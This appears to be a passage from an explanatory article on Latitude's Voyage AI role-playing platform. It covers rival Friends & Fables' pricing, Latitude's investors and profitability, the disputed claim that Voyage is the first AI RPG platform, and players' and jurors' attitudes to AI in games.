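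Voyage's rival Friends & Fables has already raised its prices. It made its premium narration model the default on every plan in November 2025, and its *Patch Notes 25.44* (2025) announced monthly prices of $19.95, $29.95 and $39.95 from December to support the change. According to its *Ready for Unlimited Adventures?*, the cheapest paid plan includes unlimited standard turns, and the subscriber's friends play for free.

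### Whether creators earn anything

Latitude's guide for creators and its rules for published worlds don't mention any payment for building worlds. The guide also has no article on selling a world or sharing in subscription income, so a creator who spends 100 hours on Pennick Cove should not count on earning anything from it.

Remixes and mods would complicate any payment scheme. A popular version of Pennick Cove might combine one person's village, another's alien devices and a third person's edits. Latitude would have to decide how much of a subscriber's fee each person had earned.

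Walton told the podcast that Latitude could work with companies that own well-known stories to turn their books or films into Voyage worlds, which the companies would then approve. He agreed with the host that a first version might take a couple of days. These deals could bring in money beyond subscriptions, but Walton didn't explain who would pay whom.

### Who has invested in Latitude

Latitude named these investors in its April release:

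- Google's AI Futures Fund
- executives from Roblox, including Craig Donato, its former chief business officer, who sits on Latitude's board
- NFX, Griffin Gaming Partners and Album VC, which are venture capital firms
- Midjourney, the company behind the AI image generator of the same name.

The release presents Google's fund and the Roblox executives as the newest of these investors. It doesn't state how much anyone invested, what share of the company they received or what Latitude is worth.

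The cost per turn has shaped Latitude's finances almost from the start. AI Dungeon's growing audience was pushing up the cost of running the models, and Latitude raised money from Album VC, Griffin and NFX, which invested in August 2020, according to its podcast. Walton believes that Latitude was OpenAI's largest customer by model use for much of that period.

Google is both an investor in Latitude and a supplier to it, so some of the money its fund invested may return to Google as payment for models and computing. This relationship could get Latitude better terms, but it could also make switching suppliers harder, which matters to a company that once depended entirely on OpenAI.

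The podcast's host, James Currier of NFX, said in early 2026 that Latitude had been profitable for about two and a half years, and Walton agreed. Currier has a stake in the company and gave no figures. If he is right, the profit came from AI Dungeon, because Voyage had not yet launched. That would mean people will pay enough for AI-written stories to support a business, but Voyage makes more model calls per turn than AI Dungeon and may have thinner margins.

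### Was Voyage the first AI role-playing platform?

Latitude's claim in its release that Voyage is "the world's first AI role-playing game (RPG) platform" is false in the ordinary sense of those words, though GamesBeat repeated a version of it.

Friends & Fables began letting users publish their worlds and discover other people's on 29 July 2024, almost 21 months before Voyage launched (Friends & Fables, *Publish Your Worlds, Discover Others! + UI updates*, 2024). The Friends & Fables site uses material from the System Reference Document 5.1, a set of *Dungeons & Dragons* rules that anyone may reuse. The company now calls its product "the ultimate AI RPG platform".

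| Product | Date | Worlds made by users | Rules | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | 2019 | Yes | Mostly written instructions to the model | Story text, notes and, later, retrieved memories |
| Friends & Fables | World publishing from July 2024 | Yes | Draws on *Dungeons & Dragons* | Long-term memories, tagged by character since 2025 |
| Voyage | April 2026 | Yes | Skill checks, levels, combat and triggers | Health, items, places, relationships and quests |

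Latitude might be able to defend the narrower claim that Voyage is the first such platform in which software keeps a full record of the world and applies the rules to it. Friends & Fables uses published rules, but its software may not enforce them, since a model could read the rules and try to follow them. Settling this would require comparing how the two systems store and change a character's health or possessions, which Latitude's release doesn't do.

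Other competitors include Runway, whose *Game Worlds Beta FAQ* describes a service where people play or build text-based worlds, with characters and stories that AI generates as they go. Hidden Door and Infinite Worlds also offer AI role-playing, but one earlier platform is enough to disprove the broad claim.

Latitude's older product, AI Dungeon, has a better claim to be first. It reached a large audience in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. According to the release, Latitude was the first company to use large language models for "open-ended game creation", which is at least plausible.

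### How players feel about AI in games

People have downloaded AI Dungeon more than 20 million times, according to the store description that AppGoblin preserved. Along with Latitude's subscription income, this shows demand for games that use AI openly. But the downloads include everyone who tried the game only once, and people who dislike AI in games probably never installed it.

Walton told the podcast that the hostility elsewhere comes from both game makers, who worry about their jobs, and players. He said players are "rightly" sceptical when a studio uses AI to make the same product faster and slightly worse, and they find it inauthentic when a company known for handmade art switches to AI. He expects them to welcome AI that gives them something they couldn't have before. Currier thought the resistance would pass in two to four years.

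This is convenient for Latitude, but it has some merit. The Friends & Fables players objected to its characters' forgetfulness, not to its use of AI. But those players had already chosen an AI game, so we can't infer from their complaints how a *Skyrim* fan would react to Voyage.

Some people in the games industry object to AI even when players never see its work. In November 2026, jurors for the Independent Games Festival, which gives awards to small studios' games, issued a statement against using AI. VGC's *Big Walk studio says it used AI ‘sparingly’* (2026) reported that House House, the studio behind *Big Walk*, responded that it had used language models sparingly, for help with coding.

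The jurors' objection doesn't fit Walton's theory that the resistance is mainly about poor value, though jurors are not a sample of players. A better game wouldn't satisfy someone who opposes AI in its code. Such a critic would reject Voyage, since AI writes its stories and, by Walton's account, a growing share of its software.
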